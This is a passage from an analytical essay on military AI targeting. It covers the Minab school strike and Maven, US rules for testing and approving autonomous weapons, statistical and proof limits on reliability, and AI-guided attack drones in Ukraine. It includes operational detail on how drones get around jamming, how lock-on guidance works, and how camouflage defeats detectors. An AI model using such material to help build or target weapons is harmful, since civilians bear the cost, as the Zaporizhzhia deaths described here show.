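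Extra reviewers help only if they use separate evidence, like the second check on Lavender's names. Five people who each miss 40% of errors would all miss about 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but close to 40% if they all relied on the same folder. At Minab, the lawyers and commanders apparently had no separate source on what the building was, so their approval added little to the DIA's old entry.

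In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan accepts that outdated intelligence probably caused the strike. She worries that human judgement becomes a procedure when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. A commander still approves each strike, but the software has already influenced which options look credible and how long the commander has to consider them. She wants states to give commanders the time and authority to question a recommendation, and to document decisions so that outsiders can trace who was responsible.

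Marijan argues this without measurements. The Minab accounts support the part about time, but they are weaker evidence that Maven distorted anyone's judgement, because reviewers with only a paper copy of the same record would also have read that the site belonged to the IRGC.

### Preventable, or the price of speed

The officials who described the inquiry called the strike a cascade of preventable failures, and a simple calculation supports them. If an analyst needed half an hour to compare a recent image of each site with its record, checking 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in one ten-hour day. Even at four hours a site, 100 analysts would finish in four days. The United States also had years to do this, since the buildings on the list were fixed and many of the records were old. On this reading, the remedy is ordinary office work, such as connecting the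 analyst's system to the main database and rechecking every record on a schedule.

The opposite reading is that a military buying software to hit a great many targets at once has little reason to use the time it saves on checks that shorten the list. Planners wanted to hit that many to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. CNN's report that commanders bypassed the warnings fits this reading well. So does the decision to leave the civilian-harm team out of planning, because even one person could have looked at the sites nearest to civilian buildings.

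The history of those teams is also the closest this case comes to the Sisyphean pattern of progress being undone. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. The Biden administration responded by expanding the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm. Hegseth then dismantled most of it, and the next large error followed. This erosion happened because a new administration had different priorities and could undo the work within months, not because of a software update or a change of terrain.

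The answer differs for fixed and moving targets. When a building has been in a database for ten years, a force is short of time to review it on the eve of war largely because it neglected the work earlier, and it can fix that in peacetime. It has no such opportunity with a missile launcher that appears for 20 minutes, so faster targeting does leave less time for review. Minab was a strike on a fixed target, and for fixed targets the evidence favours the view that governance can reduce the risk.

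It is less certain that the US military will apply that lesson. Cohen reports that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the last stage of its standard damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to supersede it. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see the investigation's interviews, which could have helped commanders who were still attacking Iran. An inquiry does little to lower m if the people choosing targets can't read it. The House and Senate have both drafted provisions to force the release of the report.

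US strikes continued to kill civilians. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5* describes an attack on 1 September in Kuhestak, 31 miles south of Minab, near a communications tower that the United States said was its target. Nobody has publicly linked that attack to AI or to an outdated record, so it isn't evidence of whether the causes of the Minab strike persist.

A ban on machine learning in targeting might not have prevented the Minab school strike. The wrong record and the order for an overwhelming attack would have remained. A ban might have shortened the target list, but probably not by removing a high-priority naval site. A narrower rule would have addressed the error directly by forbidding strikes on a fixed target unless someone had checked its use against recent images, say from the past 90 days. The software would have to block unchecked targets, not just warn about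 them, since senior officers had reportedly ignored the warnings they already had.

### Software that rechecks the intelligence

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. According to a person familiar with the work, the functions look for facts that would disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, and they have caught some anomalies. The person did not say how many they had caught or missed.

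Such a tool could save a lot of time. If ten of 1,000 targets are wrong, and the tool flags eight of them along with 5% of the correct targets, staff have about 58 to examine. At half an hour each, that takes 29 hours, compared with 500 for the full list. But staff may then stop checking the other 942. The table compares checking only the flagged targets with checking all 1,000, assuming that reviewers who check everything find half of the wrong targets they review and that staff act on every correct flag. With no tool, five wrong targets would get through.

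| | Staff check only flagged targets | Staff still check every target |
|---|---|---|
| Tool finds 8 of the 10 errors | 2 get through | 1 gets through |
| Tool finds 4 of the 10 errors | 6 get through | 3 get through |

A good tool improves on unaided review under either policy, but a poor one makes review worse if staff rely on it alone. Skitka and her colleagues' experiment suggests that people drift towards doing so. The right-hand column is also optimistic, because it assumes that staff are as good at finding the errors the tool misses as at finding the rest. If the tool and the staff both work from the same old record, neither will find the school. The tool has to draw on a separate source, such as new satellite images, public websites or an analyst's notes in another system.

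A military force can measure where it falls in the table. During exercises, it could plant 50 records of buildings it knows have changed use, without telling the reviewers, and count how many reach the final list. If ten do, m is about 20%, plus or minus 11 percentage points. Repeating the exercise with and without the tool, and with less time for each target, would replace much of the argument about human review with figures for that force's own staff. The force would have to repeat the test after each major update, so the tool does add a layer that needs checking. But planting 50 records is little work compared with a campaign of thousands of strikes.

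Contracts would also need to change. Before Minab, some staff believed that Maven would find bad intelligence, while Palantir held that this was not its job. Now that Palantir supplies a function for that purpose, the Pentagon could specify in the contract how many errors the function must find in such a test and who must fix it if it finds too few.

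## The US system of testing and approval

An exercise with 50 planted bad records would test how well reviewers catch errors in a target list. The United States already requires realistic tests of weapons, along with legal reviews and approval by senior officials. Its system is the most developed that any country has made public, so it offers the best case for the view that testing and oversight can keep the danger within known limits.

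The main rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the revision turned a vague review process into a clear procedure without adding major new limits on autonomous weapons. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again and ordered yearly reviews after that. A critical notice from the privacy group EPIC, *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. As of December 2026, the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version, so this section describes it.

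### Two approvals and a duty to retest

The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It leaves out mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that it also doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

Every covered weapon must let the people who command and operate it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". This does not require a person to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. According to Tan, US diplomats explained in 2016 that they had left "appropriate" vague on purpose because the right level of judgement changes with the setting.

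A new autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. They must confirm that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, that its design accounts for risks to people and objects it isn't meant to hit, and that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Before it enters service, they also need evidence that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

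Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles or drones. A drone that can choose its own targets can still count as semi-autonomous if the force does not intend to use it that way, but commanders need new approval before they do. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

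The waiver does not extend to testing, which is required for all covered weapons. Testers have to try each weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts. After the first operational tests, they must also test later changes to make sure they have not weakened critical safety features. If the algorithms, mission, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs both senior approvals again. This comes close to the rule that a model's approval should expire when a force moves it to a new region. The weak point is the word "substantially", because someone has to decide whether retraining a model on a few thousand images of snow changes it enough to require new approval.

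### Why target recommendations escape most of this

The directive's testing rules cover software inside a weapon that points out possible targets to the weapon's operator. A separate platform that recommends targets to a headquarters, as Maven does, is not a weapon on the most natural reading, so the rules don't apply to it. The missiles that hit the school in Minab apparently went where people had aimed them, so even flawless testing of the missiles would not have prevented the strike.

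Some new systems will be hard to categorize. Tan imagines a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group that a person selected. Tan also thinks the categories are a poor fit for AI agents, which are software that plans and carries out several steps by itself. The Pentagon announced in June that it would build a network of such agents to support targeting, according to NDTV.

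For AI outside weapons, the department has relied largely on six tenets for responsible AI that it issued in 2021. They encourage oversight and monitoring in use but are not binding. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's 300 or more AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most teams had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. Four officials said that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use.

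Congress has begun to fill this gap. The defence act for 2026 sets up a team to write mandatory rules for assessing the AI models the department uses, with more scrutiny for riskier uses, according to ARI, a group that lobbied for the provision. Those rules could cover target recommendations if the team classes them as high-risk.

### Eliminate, reduce, accept

The directive also requires weapon designers to follow MIL-STD-882, the US military's general standard for system safety, and cites the 2012 edition. Under the standard, engineers list the ways a system could cause accidental harm and look for measures against each, starting with the most effective kind. The examples in the last column are invented.

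| Order of preference | Kind of measure | Example for targeting software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Design the hazard out | Leave out the function that nominates people |
| 2 | Change the design to lower the risk | Nominate only from recently checked records |
| 3 | Add a safety device | Block any strike on an unchecked building |
| 4 | Add a warning | Show a message that the record is old |
| 5 | Rely on procedures and training | Tell staff to check the date |

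Human review is in the last row. This ranking fits what reportedly happened at Minab, where senior officers bypassed warnings and reviewers did not look at recent images.

Engineers then rate the remaining risk by its severity and probability, and a named official has to accept it in writing. If a hazard could kill someone, and the chance of that happening over the system's life is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, the risk is "high" and only the head of acquisition for that service can accept it. If the chance is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million, a less senior executive can accept it. According to the standard, the failure probability of software is hard to estimate, so the amount of checking software needs depends instead on the severity of the harm and how much control the software has.

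This is a clear case of risk management, since the system can enter service with a known danger as long as the right official signs for it. The directive takes the same approach when it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The signature makes it harder for officials to deny later that they knew of the danger, but the official accepts the risk on behalf of civilians who have no part in the decision.

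### What 3,000 clean trials prove

Suppose testers run n trials of a weapon and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Any higher failure rate would have made the clean run even less likely. For large n, the answer is very close to:

**upper limit on the failure rate = 3 ÷ n**

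A run of 300 trials without a failure supports a claim of at most 1 failure in 100, and a run of 3,000 supports a claim of at most 1 in 1,000. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 1.6 in 1,000.

Testers can get this result without understanding how the model works, so even an opaque model can have a known limit on its failures. But they need many trials. For a missile, which flies only once, 3,000 clean firings would be barely enough to move a lethal hazard into MIL-STD-882's band below 1 in 1,000. Moving it below 1 in a million would take three million. No force can afford so many live firings, so testers depend heavily on simulations and recorded images, which may leave out whatever causes failures in the field.

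The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Images from one flight share the same light, weather and vehicles. If 3,000 images come from 30 flights, and the model tends to get a whole flight right or wrong, the testers have only about 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then close to 10%, not 0.1%.

Distribution shift weakens the assumption that the trials represent actual use. Suppose that 90% of a weapon's uses resemble its tests, and it fails in 0.1% of those uses. The other 10% occur in untested conditions, where it fails 20% of the time. Its overall failure rate is about 2.1%, or 21 times the rate in conditions like those tested. An opponent who learns which conditions cause the model to fail will try to create more of them.

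Updates raise a different problem, because the 3,000 trials tested the old version. Engineers can avoid repeating some of that work by running both versions on 3,000 fresh recordings, which don't need labels. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old one is wrong too or the two disagree. If they never disagree, the disagreement rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, so the new version should fail at most about twice in 1,000 uses. But this works only when an update changes very little. If developers retrain a model because it fails in snow, the two versions should disagree about snow, and engineers need labelled images to tell which is right.

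### Proofs about neural networks

Mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tested. The usual proof concerns one image and all the slightly altered copies of it. Take a toy network that sees two pixels, with brightness a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, and computes:

**launcher score − lorry score = max(0, 2a − b) − max(0, b − a)**

If the result is positive, it labels the image "launcher". If each pixel can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the first term is smallest when a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, which gives 0.6. The second term is always zero because b stays below a. The result therefore never falls below 0.6, so this short calculation shows that all of the infinitely many images in that range get the same label.

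Real networks are much harder to verify, because the calculated range of possible values widens at each layer until it proves nothing, and exact methods become very slow. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues applied an exact method to a set of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They proved several safety properties and found inputs that violated others. Each network had about 300 units, and modern image detectors are thousands of times larger.

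The aircraft networks also had inputs such as distance, angle and speed, so the researchers could define a safe answer exactly. Nobody can write a formula that defines "school" or "fighter who has surrendered" in terms of pixels. Researchers therefore usually prove only that a label stays the same when the pixels change slightly. If the toy network had mistaken a combine harvester for a launcher, the same proof would guarantee that the wrong label stayed the same. Camouflage netting or a new camera angle changes the pixels far more than such proofs allow.

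Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model. A short program that disarms a weapon outside a marked area has a clear specification, and engineers can prove that the code meets it.

### Limits on place, time and target

A limit of this kind can bound harm even when the model is poor. Suppose that a force sends ten armed drones to look for tanks along a road. Four civilian vehicles are in the area at the start, and six more arrive every hour. If each drone can hit one vehicle, the worst case is:

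**most possible wrongful strikes = the smaller of K and C**

Here K is the number of drones and C the number of civilian vehicles that come within reach. If the model mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for tanks, a time limit has this effect:

| | Civilian vehicles within reach | Expected wrongful strikes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 7 | 0.35 | 7 |
| 6 hours | 40 | 2 | 10 |

The shorter mission cuts the expected harm by more than 80% with the same model. On an empty stretch of sea, the worst-case harm could be close to zero. The calculation leaves out bystanders, and it depends on knowing how much traffic there is, which may change when people flee.

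Limits on place and time work well because a clock and a position sensor enforce them, not the model. Jamming can corrupt the position reading, so the weapon has to disarm itself when it can't determine its location. Limits on target type are weaker, because a drone that may attack only tanks usually relies on its model to recognise them. An exception is a target that emits a physical signature, such as the radar signals that the Israeli Harpy drone has homed in on since the early 1990s.

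These limits are much less effective for target recommendations, because a list of nominations can cover a whole country and remain in use for months. The nearest equivalents are a cap on nominations and a hard block on protected places. A hard block would have saved the school in Minab only if someone had entered it as a school.

### The case its defenders make

Michael Horowitz, one of the two political scientists behind the aircraft-identification experiment, ran the Pentagon office that revised the directive. CSIS reports that he told an interviewer before the revision that "the fundamental approach in the directive remains sound". He regarded it as a responsible way to bring autonomy into weapons.

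He later sat on GC REAIM, the commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023 at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it, and Assaad and Dorsey advised it. The commission's 2025 report recommends "responsibility by design", in which developers build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start, because a system that keeps no record of how it chose a target is hard to fix once it is in service. The report also recommends limits on where and when armed forces use AI, and a red line around decisions about nuclear weapons.

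In the report's foreword, the Dutch foreign and defence ministers add that every state has an interest in reliable systems, because a model that doesn't fit the battlefield also fails its own side. This is a good reason to expect armies to test whether a weapon hits tanks. Self-interest gives them less reason to test how often it hits civilians, because those errors harm the army less.

International support for the approach has weakened. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the outcome of the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the latest summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them.

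### How safe is safe enough

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a critic of the AI industry, accept the tradition behind MIL-STD-882 and argue that AI developers are undermining it. Testing can show that a weapon fails at most once in 1,000 uses, but somebody has to set a threshold before anyone can judge whether that is good enough.

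Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the first atomic bombs and later helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed limiting deaths from nuclear power to about one a year for every 10,000 people. He thought experts in a democracy should measure risks and let the public's representatives decide which to accept. No public body has agreed on such a limit for military AI. The directive makes an under secretary responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains none.

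Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and groups that work on "AI safety" use established terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" for less rigorous exercises, and justify lower standards by citing an arms race with China. Starr's example is a fair reply to that excuse, because he developed his methods during an actual nuclear arms race and had supported the use of the bomb against Japan. Khlaaf and Myers West's argument is mainly about large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and applies less directly to a detector that only has to recognise tanks, which can be tested against a clear specification.

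They also reject human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They are right that matching the average human error rate is not enough, since every copy of a model can repeat the same flaw. But when people would otherwise plan the same strikes by hand, their error rate still matters, because a system that fails an absolute threshold could kill fewer civilians than they would.

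### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The administration's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The division that teaches the responsible-AI tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. The problems with weapons testing predate these cuts and had lasted 35 years under many administrations, according to a GAO official quoted in *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025).

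In its AI strategy of January 2026, the department said it would become an "AI-first" force. It aimed to make new commercial models available within 30 days of release, which is less time than the six-week test takes in the earlier example of the update problem. It also called for AI contracts to permit any lawful use.

This brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, whose model Claude it was already using. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the talks failed early in 2026. Anthropic said the compromise wording would have let the military ignore those safeguards "at will", while Hegseth called the company's position "fundamentally incompatible with American principles", as Good Morning America (2026) reported. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic. By early May, it had signed deals with seven other companies, including OpenAI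 and Google, according to Good Morning America (2026). An appeals court had upheld the blacklisting by 1 October, according to a headline beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

A supplier's limit on use is a safeguard that works whether or not anyone understands the model, but a customer can find another supplier within weeks. The Pentagon reasonably argues that a private company should not decide how a democracy fights. Khlaaf and Myers West object to technologists setting risk levels, and that objection would logically apply to strict levels as well as lax ones. But the White House memorandum goes beyond the question of who decides, requiring that no company be able to block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. This would rule out a supplier that enforces its limits through the software.

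In Britain, defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. One told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). The revised US targeting doctrine similarly argues that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", as quoted by NDTV.

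Some of the faster procedures are easier to defend, because delay can also be dangerous, as when an army base has no defence against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises a memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed in September. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Approvers must weigh the danger of delay, and must issue interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. However, an official who refuses a request must sign an explanation, which makes it easier to approve than to refuse.

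Hegseth has also begun creating a command for autonomous warfare, which is due to start work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The project's leaders wrote that they would use competitions, exercises and "combat performance" to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat provides the most representative trials possible, but failures in combat kill people, and a force that doesn't investigate them will count them as successes.

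### A safeguard that gives way under pressure

The US regime counts against the objection if the objection is that nothing can limit the danger. A force that tests a weapon thousands of times, uses it only in the tested conditions, and limits where and for how long it operates has good reason to estimate that the harm will be low. None of the changes in 2025 and 2026 came about because testers found these methods useless.

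The changes do support Schwarz's argument about institutions, however. Pressure to relax the rules is strongest in war, which is also when most strikes happen. Suppose that a force makes 1,000 strikes in ten years, 900 of them in a single year of war, and that 2% of strikes are wrongful under full safeguards, 6% without them, and 4% when targeting is done by hand. If the force relaxes the rules only in the year of war, it makes 56 wrongful strikes over the ten years, compared with 40 by hand and 20 if it had never relaxed them.

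Nobody knows whether the real figures look like this. The Pentagon does not publish error rates, and no public evidence links a wrongful strike to the cuts at the test office. A defence secretary can halve an office or rewrite a directive by signing a memo but can't waive a statute, which suggests that the test requirements and the staff to carry them out should be set in law. A ban would face the same pressure, and a government at war could suspend or abandon it too.

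The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would write the directive's review process into law, require systems to keep records of how they selected targets, and have the test office check them, according to the Arms Control Association. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes another provision, which would create a command for robotic systems with its own authority to run operational tests. The organisation that wants a weapon could then also test it. Support for the new command looked uncertain in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

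The Senate draft would also create a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the draft becomes law and investigators outside the chain of command can read the entries, they could compare systems that went through full testing with those that officials rushed into service.

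## Drones in Ukraine that recognise their own targets

Maven and Lavender help people at a headquarters decide what to attack. In Ukraine, both armies also put machine learning on the weapon itself. Without it, a drone depends on a human pilot, who often misses. If machine learning makes any part of targeting safer for civilians, small attack drones are a likely example.

### Why jamming led to image recognition

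Most of these weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from the drone's camera. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (March 2025) describes several ways a pilot can lose control. Portable jammers drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres of a tank or gun, so the link fails just as the drone makes its final approach. Larger jammers cover much more ground, and Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones. A drone that dives behind a hill or a building can lose its signal without any jamming. The signal can also lag by two or three seconds, during which a lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres.

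A drone with a camera and a small computer avoids these problems because it can finish the attack without a link to its operator. Both sides have increasingly worked on such drones since at least mid-2023, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it ordered that year. By August 2026, more than 200 Ukrainian companies were making drones with AI, and the defence ministry wanted the software on every drone at the front, according to UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets*.

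Both armies also avoid jamming without machine learning, by flying drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable. Jammers can't affect the cable, so the pilot keeps control until impact. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

### From the pilot's choice to the impact

CSIS describes an attack with the VGI-9, a widely used guidance system. The pilot enters a PIN, flies towards the target area and watches the signal strength. If jamming starts, the pilot can switch to a cruise mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed zone. Next, the pilot finds a target on the video, confirms it by eye and locks on. The software then flies the drone, and the pilot can make small corrections only if the link still works.

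In a similar system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, one algorithm follows the target, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Following a target is easier than recognising one. The simplest trackers store the marked patch of the picture, look for the closest match in the next frame and update the patch as the drone approaches. They can do this without identifying the object as a tank. They can still fail if smoke hides the target, or switch to a similar vehicle that passes in front.

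NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of The Fourth Law's drone. The pilot locked on to a car moving along a dirt road and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. The software takes over for the last 500 metres, which would take 18 seconds at 100 km/h.

Other systems leave more to the software. The US-made Hornet drone can reportedly flag objects for an operator, who picks one and leaves the drone to attack it. In a third arrangement, a person picks only the area. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* explains that an operator can guide a drone to the target's location and, if the link has failed, the drone then searches for the target alone. A drone that chooses its target when jamming prevents direct control is an autonomous weapon, and Semafor reported in June 2026 that drones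 in Ukraine were increasingly able to do this.

### How often the drones hit

The best available hit rates come from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and US manufacturers. If h is the share of missions that succeed, a force needs an average of 1/h drones per hit, and (1 − h)/h drones fail for each one that hits.

| Type of mission | Success rate | Drones per hit | Failures per hit |
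|---|---|---|---|
| Most cheap FPV drones, flown by hand | 10–15% | 7–10 | 6–9 |
| Highly skilled pilots, flown by hand | 30–50% | 2–3 | 1–2 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 | 0.3–0.4 |

The software roughly doubles the success rate of a highly skilled pilot and raises that of an ordinary pilot about sixfold. CSIS's interviewees said that units with guidance often need one or two drones for a target instead of eight or nine, which fits these rates. But this isn't a controlled comparison. Some interviewees sell the systems, and units may use guidance mostly against vehicles in the open, where a lock works best. The figures are also from early 2025, and jamming and software have changed since.

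"Success" is loosely defined. Operators count a strike as a success if it lands within a "reasonable" radius of the target, which is usually close enough to disable a tank. The success rate measures only whether the drone reached what the pilot had picked, so a drone that hits a farmer's lorry counts as a success if the pilot mistook it for an army lorry.

The figures also don't cover software that has to find targets for itself. A Ukrainian drone company's director told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because of camouflage. That estimate is about finding targets, so it doesn't contradict CSIS's 70–80%, which is about reaching them. If software finds 45% of the vehicles in an area and hits 75% of those, it hits about 34% of the total.

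### Stripes on Russian lorries

In June 2026, Russian forces began painting zebra stripes on lorries while Ukraine was attacking supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The engineer Todd Humphreys told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that the stripes make a vehicle look unlike the images the drone's model was trained on. People can easily recognise a striped lorry, but developers have to retrain the model on thousands of pictures of striped vehicles, and then the Russians can change the pattern. A lorry with black-and-white swirls had already appeared.

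This is almost exactly what the erosion claim describes. How much it matters depends on how fast developers can respond. The Ukrainian makers of Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises incoming drones and missiles by sound, told CSIS that they need only about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type. Developers would probably find it harder to get pictures of striped lorries 100 kilometres behind the front.

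Camouflage mainly hinders the attacker, because a drone that fails to recognise a lorry doesn't hit anyone. Retraining the model to recognise camouflaged lorries may endanger civilians, because a model that can no longer rely on green paint has to rely more on shape, and many army lorries have the same shape as civilian ones. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, warned RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses must not label school buses as military. After each retraining, developers therefore need to check how often the model mislabels civilian vehicles as well as how many army lorries it finds.

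### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A New York Times investigation published on 24 August, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), draws on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and others.

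The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model, and flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Inside, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars and are sold for civilian robots. One computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said it held images of the terrain, which could keep the drone on course, and code showing what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack.

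The investigators concluded that operators had sent the drone to the petrol station and that its software then selected a target there, probably the propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

Some of this has outside support. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the computers were its product. But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Meduza reports that the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, while The Insider says the computers came from other Russian drones.

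The missing antennas suggest that nobody was steering the drone, but not that software picked the target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that it could also have been following a preset route. The case for autonomous selection therefore depends on the code, which only Ukrainian officials and experts have described. The claim that the drone was aiming for the propane tanks is also an inference, since it hit something else. Russia has not publicly confirmed that it uses autonomous targeting, according to Outlook India (2026). Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

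If the investigators are right, the software made the final selection, but people had already chosen a petrol station and trained the software to look for propane tanks. A better system would have reached the tanks, and the explosion might have killed more people.

### The humanitarian argument

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines could spare civilians whom human soldiers would kill. The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). A soldier who is unsure whether a person in a doorway is armed may shoot first to stay alive, but a robot can wait because its survival matters less. It feels no fear or anger, and it could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. Arkin pointed to a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted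 mistreating civilians, and those with high levels of anger were more likely to have done so.

Parts of this fit Ukraine. FPV pilots work tired and under threat of attack, and CSIS finds that software reduces the effect of fatigue, stress and poor training. A drone that reaches its target is also less likely to come down on someone's house.

Being able to wait is less clearly an advantage of these drones. An FPV drone usually flies one way, and its operator is under pressure to hit something before its short-lived battery runs out. A designer could have the drone disarm itself when it finds no clear target, but that wastes a drone. Arkin also wanted software that would block unlawful attacks, which is much harder than recognising vehicles. He favoured a moratorium on such weapons until they could meet a high standard.

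Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that if Russia lets AI make decisions in attack and Ukraine refuses to do so in defence, Ukraine will lose, and that survival has to come before debates about ethics. This is a serious reason for a country under invasion to want the weapons, but it isn't evidence that they spare civilians.

### More hits and fewer strays

The effect on civilians depends on what a force does with the drones it saves. The next table uses success rates of 12.5% by hand and 75% with guidance, both within CSIS's ranges. It also uses an invented figure of 2% for how often pilots pick the wrong target.

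| | Drones | Hits | Strays | Hits on wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 800 | 100 | 700 | 2 |
| Guided, same number of hits | 133 | 100 | 33 | 2 |
| Guided, same number of drones | 800 | 600 | 200 | 12 |

If the force wants only 100 hits, guidance is clearly safer, because it removes almost all the strays and leaves the number of wrong targets unchanged. If the force keeps launching 800 drones, it has 500 fewer strays but hits ten more wrong targets. Suppose each of those ten hits kills one civilian. Guidance then lowers civilian deaths only if more than one in 50 of the avoided strays would have killed a civilian. That is unlikely in empty fields along the front but more plausible in a town. The 490 additional hits on correct targets may also shorten the war or stop attacks on civilians, but the table doesn't include these effects.

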